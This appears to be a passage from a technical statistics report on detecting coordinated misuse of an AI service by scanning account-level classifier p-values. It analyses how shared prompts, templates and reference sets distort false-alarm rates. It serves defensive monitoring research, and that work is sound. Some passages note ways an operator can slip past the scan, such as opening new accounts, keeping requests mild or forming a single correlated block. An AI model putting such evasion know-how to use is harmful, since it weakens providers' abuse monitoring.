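The provider can estimate the false-alarm rate by simulation, without any theory. It draws 10,000 uniform random numbers, runs the scan on them, repeats this many times and counts how often the result exceeds 4.02. A hundred thousand repetitions are enough to estimate a 1% rate well, but a rate of 1 in 10,000 would produce only about ten exceedances, so the recursion is better there. *Signal detection via Phi-divergences for general mixtures* (2018) recommends simulation or exact recursion over the limit formula unless the sample is "really huge".

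Switching to the Berk-Jones test would make much of this unnecessary, because Li and Siegmund find that the simple normal calculation is roughly right for it. In the example, the Berk-Jones statistic is 3.8, which corresponds to a p-value of about 0.5% with no lower limit on the thresholds. Unrestricted higher criticism gives 8% on the same data.

### Account p-values from reference accounts

All these methods take for granted that ordinary accounts have uniform p-values. A provider doesn't know the distribution of its classifier's scores, so it has to estimate each account p-value by comparison. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, study the standard method. The provider sets aside *m* reference accounts that it presumes ordinary, counts how many of them score at least as high as the account in question, and computes

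*p* = (1 + number at least as high) / (*m* + 1).

If the new account is ordinary and no two scores are equal, it is equally likely to take any of the *m* + 1 places in the combined ranking. Its p-value is then equally likely to be 1/(*m* + 1), 2/(*m* + 1) and so on up to 1, whatever the distribution of the scores. The added 1 counts the account itself and prevents a p-value of zero.

The smallest possible p-value is therefore 1/(*m* + 1). With 999 reference accounts, an account that outscores them all gets a p-value of 0.001, however blatant its requests are. A scan of *n* = 10,000 accounts whose lowest threshold is 1/*n* needs at least 9,999 reference accounts, because with fewer, no p-value can reach that threshold.

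Accounts with little activity cause a different problem, because many of them have identical scores. Suppose the score is the number of flagged requests, each account sends five requests, and the classifier flags 1% of ordinary requests. About 95% of ordinary accounts have no flags and get a p-value of 1. Accounts with one flag get 0.049 and accounts with two get 0.001, with no possible values in between. At a threshold of 0.01, the expected count is 100 of 10,000 accounts, but only about 10 ordinary accounts will fall below it. A campaign could add 40 accounts below the threshold and the total would still be under 100. These p-values don't cause false alarms, but they hide the low-volume campaigns the test is meant to find.

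Breaking ties at random makes the p-values uniform again. *Higher criticism for rare and weak non-proportional hazard deviations in survival analysis* (2023) does not do this because randomising individual tests makes the results hard to interpret. The same objection applies here, since a random number would sometimes determine whether a reviewer examines an account. *The Sparse Poisson Means Model* (2015), which applies higher criticism to counts, accepts p-values that are not quite uniform and sets the critical value by simulating the counts themselves. A provider can do the same if it knows how often ordinary requests raise a flag.

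### The cost of sharing one reference set

Even when accounts are independent, their p-values are not, because every account is compared with the same reference accounts. If the reference accounts happen to score low, every p-value will be too small. *Collective Outlier Detection and Enumeration with Conformalized Closed Testing* (2023) notes that this dependence complicates any method for combining such p-values.

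Bates and colleagues prove that the p-values of any two ordinary accounts have a correlation of 1/(*m* + 2), where *m* is the number of reference accounts. Each correlation is small, but 10,000 tested accounts form about 50 million pairs. Together, these correlations multiply the variance of a count or a sum by about 1 + *n*/*m*, where *n* is the number of tested accounts. With 10,000 reference accounts for 10,000 tested ones, the variance doubles. The standard deviation of the count at the 0.01 threshold rises from 9.9 to 14.1, and the example's excess falls from 4.02 standard deviations to 2.8. With 100,000 reference accounts, the excess is 3.8 standard deviations.

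The effect is larger when there are fewer reference accounts. With 999, the number of ordinary accounts that outscore the entire reference set averages 10, as it should, but it depends heavily on the score of the highest reference account. In about 11% of clean weeks it reaches 23 or more, enough to push the standardised excess past 4. For Fisher's method at a nominal 5%, Bates and colleagues calculate an actual false-alarm rate of 20.5% when there are three tested accounts for each reference account.

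These rates are averages over many possible reference sets, but a provider typically has only one and may use it for months. With 10,000 reference accounts, about one set in six gives more than 1.1% of ordinary accounts p-values below 0.01, so the provider would expect over 110 such accounts every week instead of 100. In the Fisher example, the worst tenth of reference sets produce a false alarm in at least 71.7% of clean periods.

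If the provider only needs the false-alarm rate to be right on average across reference sets, it can simulate the reference scores along with the others. To guard against an unlucky set, Bates and colleagues raise every p-value by a margin chosen so that, with 90% confidence, all of them are valid for the set in use. Given that set, the adjusted p-values are also independent of one another. With 1,000 reference accounts, the adjustment raises 0.025 to 0.038 and the smallest p-value from 0.001 to 0.0046, which would wipe out the example's 40% excess over the expected count. With 100,000 reference accounts, their large-sample formula raises 0.01 only to about 0.011, so collecting more reference accounts is probably the better use of effort.

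### When the reference accounts differ from the rest

The ranking argument holds even if the classifier is poor. *Calibrated Order-Randomized Rosenblatt Tests* (2026) points out that p-values of this kind test only whether new data are exchangeable with the reference sample, meaning that swapping new and reference items would not change any probabilities. An error that affects both groups equally therefore does not raise the false-alarm rate. For the same reason, a campaign that was already running when the provider collected its reference history will look normal.

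The harm comes from errors that affect the groups differently. A classifier may rate Portuguese requests slightly higher than English ones, or a coding product may attract different requests than a chat app does. Request volume also matters, because if an account's score is the rating of its highest-rated request, an account with 40 requests has nearly twice the chance of an extreme score as one with 20.

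Such an error can be far too small to matter for any one account and still set off the scan. Suppose that the share of ordinary accounts below a threshold *t* is really *t*(1 + δ). The expected standardised excess is then δ√(*nt*/(1 − *t*)) instead of zero. With 10,000 accounts, it reaches 4.02 in any of these cases:

- 1.4% of ordinary accounts have p-values below 0.01;
- 5.9% have p-values below 0.05;
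- 52% have p-values below 0.5.

The last case occurs when ordinary accounts score only a twentieth of a standard deviation higher than the reference accounts. A scan with a nominal false-alarm rate of 1% would then fire in about half of all clean weeks. For comparison, a campaign of 50 accounts among 100,000 is detectable only if its scores are shifted by two or three standard deviations. Stopping the scan at *t* = 0.1 helps a little, because the shift that produces 4.02 rises from 0.05 to about 0.07. The problem gets worse as the number of accounts grows, and with a million accounts a tenth of the error has the same effect.

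One fix is to compare each account only with similar reference accounts, but this leaves fewer reference accounts for each comparison. Splitting 100,000 reference accounts by ten languages, five products and four levels of activity leaves an average of 500 per group, so the smallest possible p-value in a typical group is about 0.002.

Another option, which Donoho and Jin take from the statistician Bradley Efron, is to re-centre and rescale the z-scores using the mean and standard deviation of the population under test. This removes a uniform shift if campaign accounts are rare, but it doesn't correct the shape of the tail. One of Donoho and Jin's examples suggests how much that can matter. They compared 3,571 genes between two types of leukaemia and rescaled the scores in this way. Simulated normal scores gave a p-value of about 0.00005. When they instead shuffled each gene's measurements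 among the patients, separately for each gene, and recomputed the scan 1,000 times, the p-value was about 0.01, or 200 times larger. Shuffling the genes separately also destroys any correlation between them, so the difference most likely comes from scores that were not quite normal.

### Ranks, signs and shuffles

Some versions of the test need neither a known null distribution nor a reference set. *Sparse Anomaly Detection Across Referentials* (Stoepker, Castro and Arias-Castro, 2023) applies one to pharmaceutical manufacturing. A provider could use the same method to compare accounts with one another. Suppose each account has a suspicion score for each of several days. The provider ranks all accounts within each day, breaking ties at random, then averages each account's ranks and runs a higher criticism scan on the averages. If no account is anomalous, every ordering on every day is equally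 likely, so the distribution of the result depends only on the numbers of accounts and days. The provider can tabulate this distribution once by simulation, and the false-alarm guarantee holds at any sample size. Stoepker and colleagues find that using ranks reduces power only slightly for many common models.

The method needs repeated measurements. With a single score per account, the ranks are always 1 to *n* in some order, so the test can never give a positive result. The method also relies on two strong assumptions about ordinary users. All their scores on a given day must follow the same distribution, though it may change from day to day, and one account's scores on different days must be independent. But users have habits, so someone who writes political comments on Monday will probably write more on Tuesday. If an account's ranks on any two days of a week have a correlation of just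 0.1, the variance of its average rank is 1.6 times what the test assumes, and roughly 330 of 10,000 ordinary accounts pass a threshold that should admit 100. The standardised excess would be about 23.

*Distribution-Free Tests for Sparse Heterogeneous Mixtures* (Arias-Castro and Wang, 2013) replaces the known null distribution with the assumption that ordinary values are as likely to lie a given distance above zero as below it. The test sorts the values by absolute value, largest first. For each *k*, it subtracts the number of negatives from the number of positives among the first *k* values, divides by √*k*, and keeps the maximum. If 70 of the first 100 values are positive, the result at *k* = 100 is 40/10, or 4. In the bell-curve model, the test has the same detection boundary as higher criticism.

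A provider could apply this method to the change in each account's score since the previous week. Each account then serves as its own control, so stable differences in language, product and habits cancel out. This assumes that an ordinary account's score is as likely to rise by a given amount as to fall by it, which is false when an event such as the start of an election campaign pushes many scores in the same direction. New accounts have no previous week to compare, so an operator coordinating misuse can avoid the comparison by opening new accounts.

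Permutation tests obtain the null distribution by shuffling the real data, as in the leukaemia example. Stoepker and colleagues describe an earlier version that shuffles the raw scores among accounts, which is valid if all scores follow the same distribution across accounts and days. The shuffling also assumes that ordinary accounts behave independently, and it breaks up any group that acts together. Khilar therefore avoids shuffling and sets thresholds from whole past weeks, which keeps benign coordination intact.

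## Theory: what shared prompts, devices and templates do to the false-alarm rate

The calculations so far assume that ordinary accounts are independent. When accounts share a prompt, a device or a template, the expected number of accounts below a threshold stays the same, but the actual number varies much more from week to week.

### How sharing ties accounts together

When many people paste the same prompt, the classifier gives each copy nearly the same rating. How strongly this correlates the accounts' scores depends on what else they send. Suppose an account's score is the average rating of its requests, and all ratings vary equally. If two accounts each send five requests, one of them the copied prompt, their scores have a correlation of 0.2. If they each send 40 requests, the correlation is only 0.025. Averaging therefore makes the correlation small for heavy users, but not for the low-volume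 accounts among which a campaign hides. If the score is instead the highest rating, one alarming prompt that spreads widely can give every account that pastes it the same score, whatever else those accounts sent.

Devices and addresses affect what counts as an account. If a provider identifies users by internet address, a whole university can look like one very busy account, which makes that account's p-value wrong but doesn't correlate it with any other account's. A commuter whose phone keeps changing networks appears as several accounts with the same habits, and their p-values rise and fall together. A provider can also introduce correlation by adding points to the score of every account that shares a device with a flagged one.

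A company template affects every account that uses it at once. If 50 sales accounts send their requests through one template and the firm rewrites it to sound more urgent, all 50 scores move on the same day. They stay there until someone rewrites the template again, so the 50 accounts can raise the count for months.

### The variance of the count

For independent accounts, the variance of the count *N*(*t*) is *nt*(1 − *t*), of which each account contributes *t*(1 − *t*). For dependent accounts, each ordered pair also adds a covariance, which is *r* × *t*(1 − *t*), where *r* is the correlation between the two accounts' threshold crossings:

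*r* = (probability that both cross − *t*²) / (*t*(1 − *t*)).

If all *n* accounts sit in blocks of *m*, and different blocks are independent, each account has *m* − 1 partners. That makes *n*(*m* − 1) ordered pairs, so

variance of *N*(*t*) = *nt*(1 − *t*) × [1 + (*m* − 1)*r*].

If the members of each block always cross together, *r* is 1 and the variance is *m* times as large. The expected count is still *nt*, because an expected value doesn't depend on how the accounts are related. *Variance of the number of false discoveries* (Owen, 2005) describes the same contrast for genetic tests, where the expected number of false discoveries is easy to obtain, but dependence between tests changes the variance of that number so much that the formula for independent tests is inadequate.

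*Statistical tests for the intersection of independent lists of genes* (2012) gives a small example in which the expected number of chance matches is about 0.37. If the genes are independent, the count follows a Poisson distribution with that mean, and the chance of two or more matches is about 5%. If the genes come in perfectly correlated pairs, the count is twice a Poisson variable with mean 0.187. The expected number of matches is the same, but the chance of two or more rises to about 17%.

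Each block of accounts adds variance in proportion to the square of its size. One block of 316 accounts therefore adds about as much variance as 40 blocks of 50, so a provider that checks only the typical block size could miss the customer whose accounts add the most.

### Forty blocks among 10,000 accounts

Return to the week in which 140 of 10,000 accounts had p-values below 0.01. Suppose that 8,000 of the accounts are independent and the other 2,000 sit in 40 innocent blocks of 50, with one shared p-value per block. Each account's p-value is uniform, as the independence null requires, and the expected count is still 100. The variance at *t* = 0.01 is now the sum of two parts:

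- the independent accounts contribute 8,000 × 0.01 × 0.99 = 79;
- the blocks contribute 2,000 × 0.01 × 0.99 × 50 = 990.

The total variance is 1,069 and the standard deviation is 32.7, compared with 99 and 9.9 under independence. The surplus of 40 accounts therefore falls from 4.0 standard deviations to 1.2, even though four-fifths of the accounts are independent.

A bell curve describes this count poorly because each block crosses the threshold as a unit. In a clean week, the count depends mostly on how many of the 40 blocks fall below 0.01.

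| Blocks below 0.01 | Share of clean weeks | Average count |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | 80 |
| One | 27% | 130 |
| Two or more | 6% | 180 or more |

If one block falls below the threshold, the count reaches 140 when at least 90 of the independent accounts also fall below it, which has a probability of about 14%. If two blocks fall below it, the count is almost certain to reach 140. Together, these two cases bring the count to 140 in about 10% of clean weeks, whereas the calculation that assumed independence gave 1 in 30,000.

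The blocks also make campaigns harder to detect. In two weeks out of three, no block falls below 0.01 and the count averages 80. A campaign that adds 40 accounts in such a week raises the average count only to 120, an excess of 2.0 standard deviations on the provider's scale.

The scan also tests other thresholds, which makes false alarms more common. If the lowest p-value of any block is *q*, the count at threshold *q* is about 50 + 8,000*q*, against an expected 10,000*q*, so the excess is 50 − 2,000*q*. The excess divided by the standard deviation under independence, 100√(*q*(1 − *q*)), is more than 4 whenever *q* is below about 0.0076. The probability that at least one of 40 blocks has a p-value that low is 1 − 0.9924⁴⁰, or 26%, so the result of a scan over thresholds up to *t* = 0.01 exceeds 4 in roughly a quarter of clean weeks.

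A scan that continues to *t* = 0.5 has a much higher false-alarm rate, because it can also pass 4 with two blocks below 0.021, three below 0.037, four below 0.055 and so on. Stepping through these bounds one at a time, with the independent accounts held at their expected number, gives a rate of about 60%, compared with a nominal rate of about 1% for a cut-off of 4. Khilar's realised rate on real traffic was only 7.5%, so the example is probably more clumped than that traffic.

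The provider would have to raise the cut-off to about 31 to bring the false-alarm rate back to 1%. In one clean week out of a hundred, some block has a p-value below 0.00025. About 52 accounts then fall below a threshold where the provider expects 2.5, with a standard deviation of 1.6, so the count is about 31 standard deviations above expectation. At *t* = 0.01, a campaign would need over 300 surplus accounts to reach that cut-off.

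These rates assume that every block draws a new p-value each week. But templates can last for months, which makes false alarms uneven over time. A provider whose customers use mild templates may see no false alarms, while another with the same number of blocks sees one every week. *Beware of counter-intuitive levels of false discoveries in datasets with strong intra-correlations* reports a similar pattern across about 610,000 datasets with no real effects. With correlated features, a standard procedure found nothing in more than 95% of datasets, but in some of the rest it falsely reported effects in as many as a fifth of all features. A provider that tests its scan on a few quiet months may therefore still see many false alarms later.

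### Why crossings can be less correlated than scores

In the example, all accounts in a block have exactly the same p-value. Usually their p-values will only be similar, and then *r* can be much smaller than the correlation between their scores. If two accounts' z-scores follow a bivariate normal distribution with correlation ρ, *r* depends on the threshold as follows.

| Correlation of scores | *r* at *t* = 0.5 | *r* at *t* = 0.05 | *r* at *t* = 0.01 | *r* at *t* = 0.001 |
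|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.002 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| 0.9 | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.44 |

An account usually reaches an extreme score only when the factors it shares with its block and its own random variation both raise its score. The other members get the shared increase but not the random one, so most of them fall short. Even when two accounts' scores have a correlation of 0.99, if one passes the 1% threshold, the other misses it about 15% of the time.

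If the scores are jointly normal and ρ is positive, *r* cannot exceed ρ. This follows from a bound in *Optimal Radial Weighting for Robust Mutual Fund Selection* (2026), which limits the variance of such a count to *nt*(1 − *t*) times the largest eigenvalue of the correlation matrix. In a block of *m* accounts with equal correlations ρ, that eigenvalue is 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ. A provider that knows only ρ can therefore use it in place of *r*, which often overestimates the variance but never underestimates it.

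If the 40 blocks had score correlations of 0.5 instead of sharing a p-value, the standard deviation at *t* = 0.01 would be 14.7 and the surplus of 40 would be 2.7 standard deviations. The ratio of the true standard deviation to the assumed one also varies with *t*. It is about 2 at *t* = 0.5, 1.5 at 0.01 and 1.2 at 0.001.

Sun and Stephens (2018), in *Solving the Empirical Bayes Normal Means Problem with Correlated Noise*, found this pattern in genetic data. They repeatedly drew two random groups of five from 119 liver samples and tested 10,000 genes for differences between the groups, none of which could be real. In one such comparison, the middle of the z-score distribution was as wide as that of a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1.6. Independent scores with that spread would have put about 43 genes past the Bonferroni threshold, but none passed it. Correlation had widened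 what they call the "shoulders" of the distribution and barely changed the far tails. A provider that scans across thresholds is exposed to this widening because most of the scan's range lies in the shoulders.

Sun and Stephens also point out that strong correlations can leave a histogram unchanged. If the accounts come in perfectly matched pairs and different pairs are independent, a histogram of 10,000 z-scores still looks normal, so the provider can't check independence by looking at it. A scan is far more sensitive to the pairing. Pairs double the variance of the count at *t* = 0.01, so its standard deviation is 14 accounts instead of 10, and an apparent excess of 4.0 standard deviations is really 2.8.

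Even a weak correlation across the whole population can raise the standard deviation of the count almost as much as the 40 blocks of exact copies do. Suppose every pair of the 10,000 accounts has a score correlation of 0.01, perhaps because a news story shifts everyone's requests in the same direction. At *t* = 0.01, *r* is then only about 0.0007, but each account is paired with 9,999 others, so the standard deviation nearly triples.

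Such correlation can also make a week without misuse produce fewer extreme scores than expected. Efron (2008), in *Microarrays, Empirical Bayes and the Two-Groups Model*, compares two genetic studies whose z-scores should have had a standard deviation of about 1. The central scores were visibly too spread out in the breast cancer study, but had a standard deviation of only 0.75 in the HIV study, which Efron considers a plausible effect of correlation between genes. The breast cancer correlations could easily produce a standard deviation of 1.10, which would more than double the number of ordinary scores below −3.

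### When whole groups do reach the tail together

The reassuring part of the table depends on members' scores being jointly normal. Suppose the members of a block behave independently in 99 weeks out of 100, but in the remaining week a class assignment puts all of them in the top 1%. Each member's scores still follow the standard bell curve over time. The correlation between two members' scores is only about 0.07, yet *r* at the 0.01 threshold is 1. A provider that measured the score correlation and used the normal formula would conclude that this class hardly mattered.

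Clarke and Hall (2009), in *Robustness of multiple testing procedures against dependence*, explain when such clusters form. They model each test statistic as a weighted sum of independent random disturbances, some of which it shares with neighbouring statistics. If large disturbances are very rare, as with a bell curve, a statistic crosses a high level only when several moderate disturbances line up. The alignment doesn't carry over to the next statistic, so crossings don't cluster, and tests that assume independence become accurate as the number of statistics grows. If the disturbances have very heavy tails, a single enormous one can push several neighbouring statistics above the level together.

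A copied prompt with an extreme rating behaves like the enormous disturbance. Ordinary similarity of topic or language is probably closer to the bell-curve case. Which of the two dominates has to be measured in a provider's traffic, and the result may differ between accounts that share an essay assignment and accounts that share an interest in energy prices.

Clarke and Hall's favourable result covers only very strict thresholds, which only a few tests would cross by chance. *Strong approximations of level exceedences related to multiple hypothesis testing* (2010) extends the guarantee to somewhat looser thresholds. Both results are for large numbers of tests, and neither covers a scan that runs up to *t* = 0.5.

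### Hall and Jin on strong dependence

*Properties of Higher Criticism Under Strong Dependence* (Hall and Jin, 2008) studies how dependence affects higher criticism itself. It considers *n* normal observations in a row, where the correlation between two observations falls from 1 to zero as the distance between them grows to about *n*^κ. A larger κ means longer-range dependence. The motivation is astronomical images, in which neighboring pixels have similar noise.

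Short-range dependence, such as dependence that decays exponentially with distance, has no first-order effect. Hall and Jin measure effects as powers of *n*, however, so their analysis leaves out constant factors that still affect the provider's false-alarm rate. For example, exact pairs multiply the standard deviation by 1.4 at any population size.

Under strong dependence, the scan behaves roughly as if the data consisted of blocks of *n*^κ identical values, so only *N* = *n*^(1−κ) values carry separate information. When κ is 1 or more, the whole population acts like a single observation. When κ is below 1, the count of threshold crossings is about *n*^κ times the count among *N* independent values, and the cut-off for any fixed false-alarm rate grows like the square root of the block size. For blocks of 50, the cut-off must be about seven times higher, at about 28 instead of 4. Hall and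 Jin also advise against thresholds much below 1/*N*, where most clean samples contain no values.

The higher cut-off makes campaigns harder to detect. Suppose all 10,000 accounts sit in blocks of 50, which leaves 200 independent values, and a campaign of 80 accounts is scattered across the population. In the large-population limit, higher criticism could detect the campaign at a shift of about 0.7 standard deviations if all accounts were independent. With the blocks, the smallest detectable shift is about 2.3 standard deviations.

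Hall and Jin's simulations show a similar loss. They used 65,536 observations and 100 repetitions per setting, with a cut-off scaled to the strength of dependence. With a dependence range of about 9, the scan missed 10% of signals, each with roughly 84 observations and a shift of 3.0. With a range of about 84, it missed 41%, although each signal had about 450 observations and a shift of 2.6. The false-alarm rates were 2% and 3%, respectively.

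Shared blocks distort the false-alarm rate much less when the test uses the largest single score. Its cut-off depends on the chance that at least one account crosses a very strict threshold, and a block of 50 accounts that cross together counts as one event instead of 50. In the example with 40 blocks, the Bonferroni cut-off for a 1% false-alarm rate is a p-value of 0.000001. The population contains 8,040 separate draws, so the actual false-alarm rate is 0.8%, slightly below the nominal 1%.

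The maximum can also keep its power when accounts are dependent. For the 80 accounts above, the limiting shift is about 1.3, with or without the blocks. Higher criticism needs a smaller shift than the maximum when accounts are independent and a larger one when they are strongly dependent, so the provider can't choose between the two tests from the size of the campaign alone. These limits are too optimistic for real populations. An operator can also defeat the maximum by keeping every request mild.

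Dependence can even help a provider that knows its structure. Hall and Jin describe a test that uses the differences between neighbouring values instead of the values themselves. If two neighbours are normally almost identical, a small signal added to one is easy to see, and in Hall and Jin's model this test detects signals far too faint for the scan. A provider could similarly look for one account that departs from its firm's template. But the test needs an accurate model of the dependence, and it offers no advantage against a campaign whose accounts form their own tightly correlated block.

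### A limit theorem for dependent accounts

A theorem from 2025 seems to avoid these problems. *Asymptotics of higher criticism via Gaussian approximation* proves that, under certain conditions, the scan of dependent normal scores has the same limiting distribution as Jaeschke's formula gives for independent ones, and concludes that higher criticism is robust to dependence. The proof uses the effect in the table above. At small enough thresholds, imperfectly correlated normal scores cross nearly independently, so the extra covariance becomes negligible.

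The theorem assumes that scores are normal and stationary, which means that the pattern of dependence is the same all along the sequence. Dependence must fade exponentially with distance, and no two scores can have a correlation arbitrarily close to 1, which rules out exact copies. The scan must also stay between (ln *n*)^*c*/*n* and 1/(ln *n*)^*d*, where *c* is greater than 8 and *d* is greater than 1.5.

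For 10,000 accounts, the upper limit on the thresholds is at most about 0.036, while the lower limit is more than 5,000. A p-value cannot exceed 1, so no threshold satisfies both limits. Some thresholds do once the number of accounts, *n*, passes about 300 trillion. The proof may require much stronger conditions than the result needs, but as it stands the theorem cannot be used to judge the accuracy of a scan on any real population of users.

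The requirement that dependence fade with distance is harder to apply to accounts because they have no natural order, unlike genes on a chromosome or pixels in an image. But the value of the scan doesn't depend on the order in which the provider lists the accounts, so it is enough that a suitable order exists, even if nobody knows it. For example, if accounts fell into small separate blocks, listing each block's members together would make dependence end at the edge of the block.

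Real accounts belong to several groups at once. A student can share an assignment with classmates, an internet address with a hall of residence and a viral prompt with strangers in other countries, and no single ordering of the accounts places all of these people close together. Other influences, such as an election or an update to the classifier, affect every account, so the correlation they cause doesn't fade with distance in any ordering. The assumption that correlation fades with distance is therefore plausible for small, separate workplaces or classes, but implausible for a provider's whole population.

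In their 2015 review, Donoho and Jin acknowledge that using higher criticism directly can be unsatisfactory when the data are strongly correlated. They add that a known correlation can be an advantage if the test accounts for it, and several later tests are designed to do so.

### Three readings of a rejection

When the scan rejects the independence null, the explanation may be bad account p-values, benign coordination or a campaign.

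Account p-values can be wrong even when the accounts are unconnected, for example because a classifier rates some languages higher than others. Efron also lists dependence within a single case's data as a cause. Requests from one account may depend on each other, so 20 requests carry less evidence than the formula assumes. Efron's clearest example compares the mathematics results of advantaged and disadvantaged pupils in 3,748 Californian high schools. The scores had a standard deviation of about 1.5 instead of the 1 assumed by the theoretical null, although the way the data were collected seemed to rule out correlation between schools. Using the theoretical null produced eight times as many "significant" schools, a result that Efron found completely untrustworthy.

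With benign coordination, the rejection is correct, since the accounts really aren't independent, but it has nothing to do with misuse.

The pattern of the excess helps somewhat to tell these causes apart. A miscalibrated classifier tends to produce an excess every week, spread over many unrelated accounts and largest at loose thresholds. A block tends to appear suddenly, as dozens of accounts with nearly the same p-value. Loose similarity between normal scores does not easily explain an excess confined to the far tail, so such an excess is better evidence of real misuse, provided the accounts in it are not copies of one another.

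None of this distinguishes benign coordination from a campaign, because 50 accounts following the same brief form a block whether an operator or a teacher wrote it. The reviewer has to use other evidence to find out who wrote the brief and why.

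## Theory: tests built to tolerate dependent accounts

In the example with 40 blocks, the provider had to raise the scan's cut-off from 4 to 31 to bring the false-alarm rate back to 1%, and at 31 the scan misses most campaigns. Better repairs exist, but some require the provider to know which accounts are correlated, and the others lose much of the scan's power against mild campaigns.

### Collapsing each block to one p-value

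The simplest fix is to replace each block with a single p-value. The 10,000 accounts then give 8,040 independent p-values, one for each of the 8,000 unlinked accounts and one for each of the 40 blocks. With these, the usual cut-off of about 4 again gives a false-alarm rate of about 1%.

Collapsing the blocks also makes a campaign of unlinked accounts easier to detect. At *t* = 0.01 the expected count after collapsing is 80, with a standard deviation of 8.9, so a campaign that adds 40 accounts produces an excess of about 4.5 standard deviations. Without collapsing, the same campaign usually brings the count to about 120 against an expected 100, an excess of only 2.0 standard deviations. Collapsing also makes a count of 140 easier to interpret. If one block supplies 50 of those accounts, the collapsed count is 91, only 1.2 standard deviations above expectation, but if all 140 are unlinked,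 the count stays at 140, which is 6.7 standard deviations above.

In this example all members of a block have the same p-value. When they differ, the provider needs a rule for choosing the block's p-value. Twice the median is valid however the members depend on one another. The smallest p-value is not valid, because among 50 nearly independent members it would fall below 0.01 in about 40% of clean weeks. Doubling the median is a case of Rüger's rule, which Vovk and Wang (2012) discuss alongside several others in *Combining p-values via averaging*. They also point out that a combined p-value is itself a valid p-value, so it can be combined again, though the result may be overly cautious.

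Collapsing only works for blocks that the provider knows about. If it finds 30 of the 40 blocks, each of the other ten still counts as 50 accounts, and a single one of them pushes the scan past 4 in about 13% of clean weeks. A copied prompt may leave no obvious link between accounts, especially if users reword it. But if the provider merges all accounts that have anything in common, chains of links could collapse the accounts of much of a university into one p-value, because a student shares a class with some people and an internet address with others.

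A more serious problem is that the campaign may itself be a block. If the operator's 50 accounts share a template, the provider replaces them with a single p-value of perhaps 0.03, which would not stand out among those of ordinary accounts. The provider could collapse only groups it has reason to trust, such as the staff accounts of a paying firm, but the scan would then still count each account in a school class, or each account using a viral prompt, separately.

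### Using the correlations

A test can also keep all the accounts and adjust for the correlations between their scores. *Innovated Higher Criticism for Detecting Sparse Signals in Correlated Noise* (Hall and Jin, 2010) subtracts from each score the part that other scores predict. Suppose two accounts have z-scores *x*₁ and *x*₂ that, when both accounts are ordinary, have a correlation of 0.9. If the scores are jointly normal, the difference *x*₂ − 0.9*x*₁ is independent of *x*₁ and has a standard deviation of √(1 − 0.9²), or about 0.436. Dividing the difference by 0.436 gives a new score with a standard deviation of 1. If the second account belongs to a campaign that shifts its z-score by 1.9, and the first does not, the new score shifts by 1.9/0.436, or about 4.4.

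For a whole population, let Σ be the matrix of correlations between accounts. Hall and Jin multiply the scores by a triangular matrix *U*, chosen so that *U*Σ*U*ᵀ is the identity matrix, which makes the noise independent. Each campaign account now leaves traces in several neighbouring scores. To gather these traces, a second step replaces each score with a weighted sum of *b* neighbouring ones. These sums are correlated with one another over a band of width 2*b* − 1, so the final statistic, *innovated higher criticism*, includes a correction:

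iHC = (higher criticism of the new scores) / √(2*b* − 1).

In a large population, the gain depends on the diagonal entries of Σ⁻¹. These equal 1 when accounts are independent and are never lower, so independent accounts are the hardest case for this test. If the entries all equal γ, the smallest detectable shift falls by a factor of √γ. For example, if all accounts are in blocks of 50, scores within each block have a correlation of 0.5, and the campaign's accounts are scattered among the blocks, then γ is 1.96. The smallest detectable shift for 50 campaign accounts among 100,000 then falls from 1.9 to about 1.4.

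The gain disappears if the campaign's accounts form a single correlated block. When both accounts in the pair above belong to the campaign, the subtraction removes most of the signal, reducing the second account's shift from 1.9 to 0.4. No other test of the scores could recover much. If 50 campaign accounts have pairwise score correlations of 0.5, the best possible combination of their scores has a shift only 1.4 times that of a single account. The method also can't handle accounts whose scores are exact copies, because Σ then has no inverse, so the provider would have to merge the duplicates first.

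*Generalized higher criticism* leaves the scores alone and corrects the scan's denominator. In the form that Jiang, London and colleagues (2020), in *Higher Criticism Tuned Regression for Weak and Sparse Signals*, give, adapted to the notation here, it is

GHC = maximum over *t* of (*N*(*t*) − *nt*) / √(estimated variance of *N*(*t*)),

where the variance includes the covariances between accounts. In the 40-block example, this correction reduces the surplus of 40 accounts from 4.0 standard deviations to 1.2.

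Correcting the variance does not make 4 the right cut-off, because the counts still come in clumps. Any block with a p-value below about 0.0013 pushes the corrected statistic past 4, and this alone causes false alarms in about 5% of clean weeks. Gui, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Validity and Power of Heavy-Tailed Combination Tests under Asymptotic Dependence*, found a similar failure in a version of Fisher's method that matches the mean and variance of dependent p-values. With heavy-tailed scores, it produced false alarms more often than its nominal 0.5% rate, even though they supplied the true correlations.

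The provider therefore needs the distribution of the whole statistic. Sun and Lin (2017), in *Set-Based Tests for Genetic Association Using the Generalized Berk-Jones Statistic*, show how to calculate p-values for a version of the Berk-Jones statistic that accounts for correlation. They report that it has advantages over generalized higher criticism when signals are moderately rare.

### Why genetics can estimate the correlations

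Sun and Lin designed their test for sets of genetic markers, which are positions where people's DNA commonly differs. *Detection boundary and Higher Criticism approach for rare and weak genetic effects* (2014) computes the correlations among markers from the genotypes. Each person in a study is another observation of the same markers, so a study of several thousand people can measure the correlations among a few dozen markers accurately.

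For a provider, accounts correspond to markers and weeks to people. Its 10,000 accounts form about 50 million pairs, each with only 52 observations in a year. An estimated correlation has a standard error of about 0.14, but a correlation of just 0.01 across the whole population is enough to nearly triple the standard deviation of the count. Innovated higher criticism also needs the inverse of the correlation matrix, and a matrix estimated from 52 weeks has no inverse. Hall and Jin consider noise that behaves like a time series, which has far fewer unknowns. Even then, their conditions require a history somewhat longer than the series under test.

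Correlations between accounts also change as students finish courses and firms rewrite templates, and new accounts have no history from which to estimate them. If the provider assumes a correlation of 0.9 for a pair whose true correlation has dropped to 0.5, the transformed score has a standard deviation of 2.2 instead of 1. If this happened throughout the population, about 14% of ordinary accounts would exceed a threshold that only 1% should exceed.

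The provider could estimate fewer numbers, such as one average correlation for classmates and another for colleagues who share a template. Generalized higher criticism might work tolerably with such averages, because its denominator depends only on the total covariance at each threshold. But the provider would again have to know which accounts are linked. Jiang and colleagues considered both modified statistics and kept the standard one, partly because of the computation required. Finding *U* takes about *n*³/3 operations, which is manageable for 10,000 accounts, but for a million accounts the correlation matrix alone has a trillion entries.

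### Ten p-values, ten rules

Other tests do not use the correlations. They combine the p-values by a rule that dependence affects less, or not at all. Suppose ten accounts have the p-values 0.006, 0.008, 0.01, 0.012, 0.02, 0.15, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. The table shows the combined p-value from each rule, with Fisher's method for comparison.

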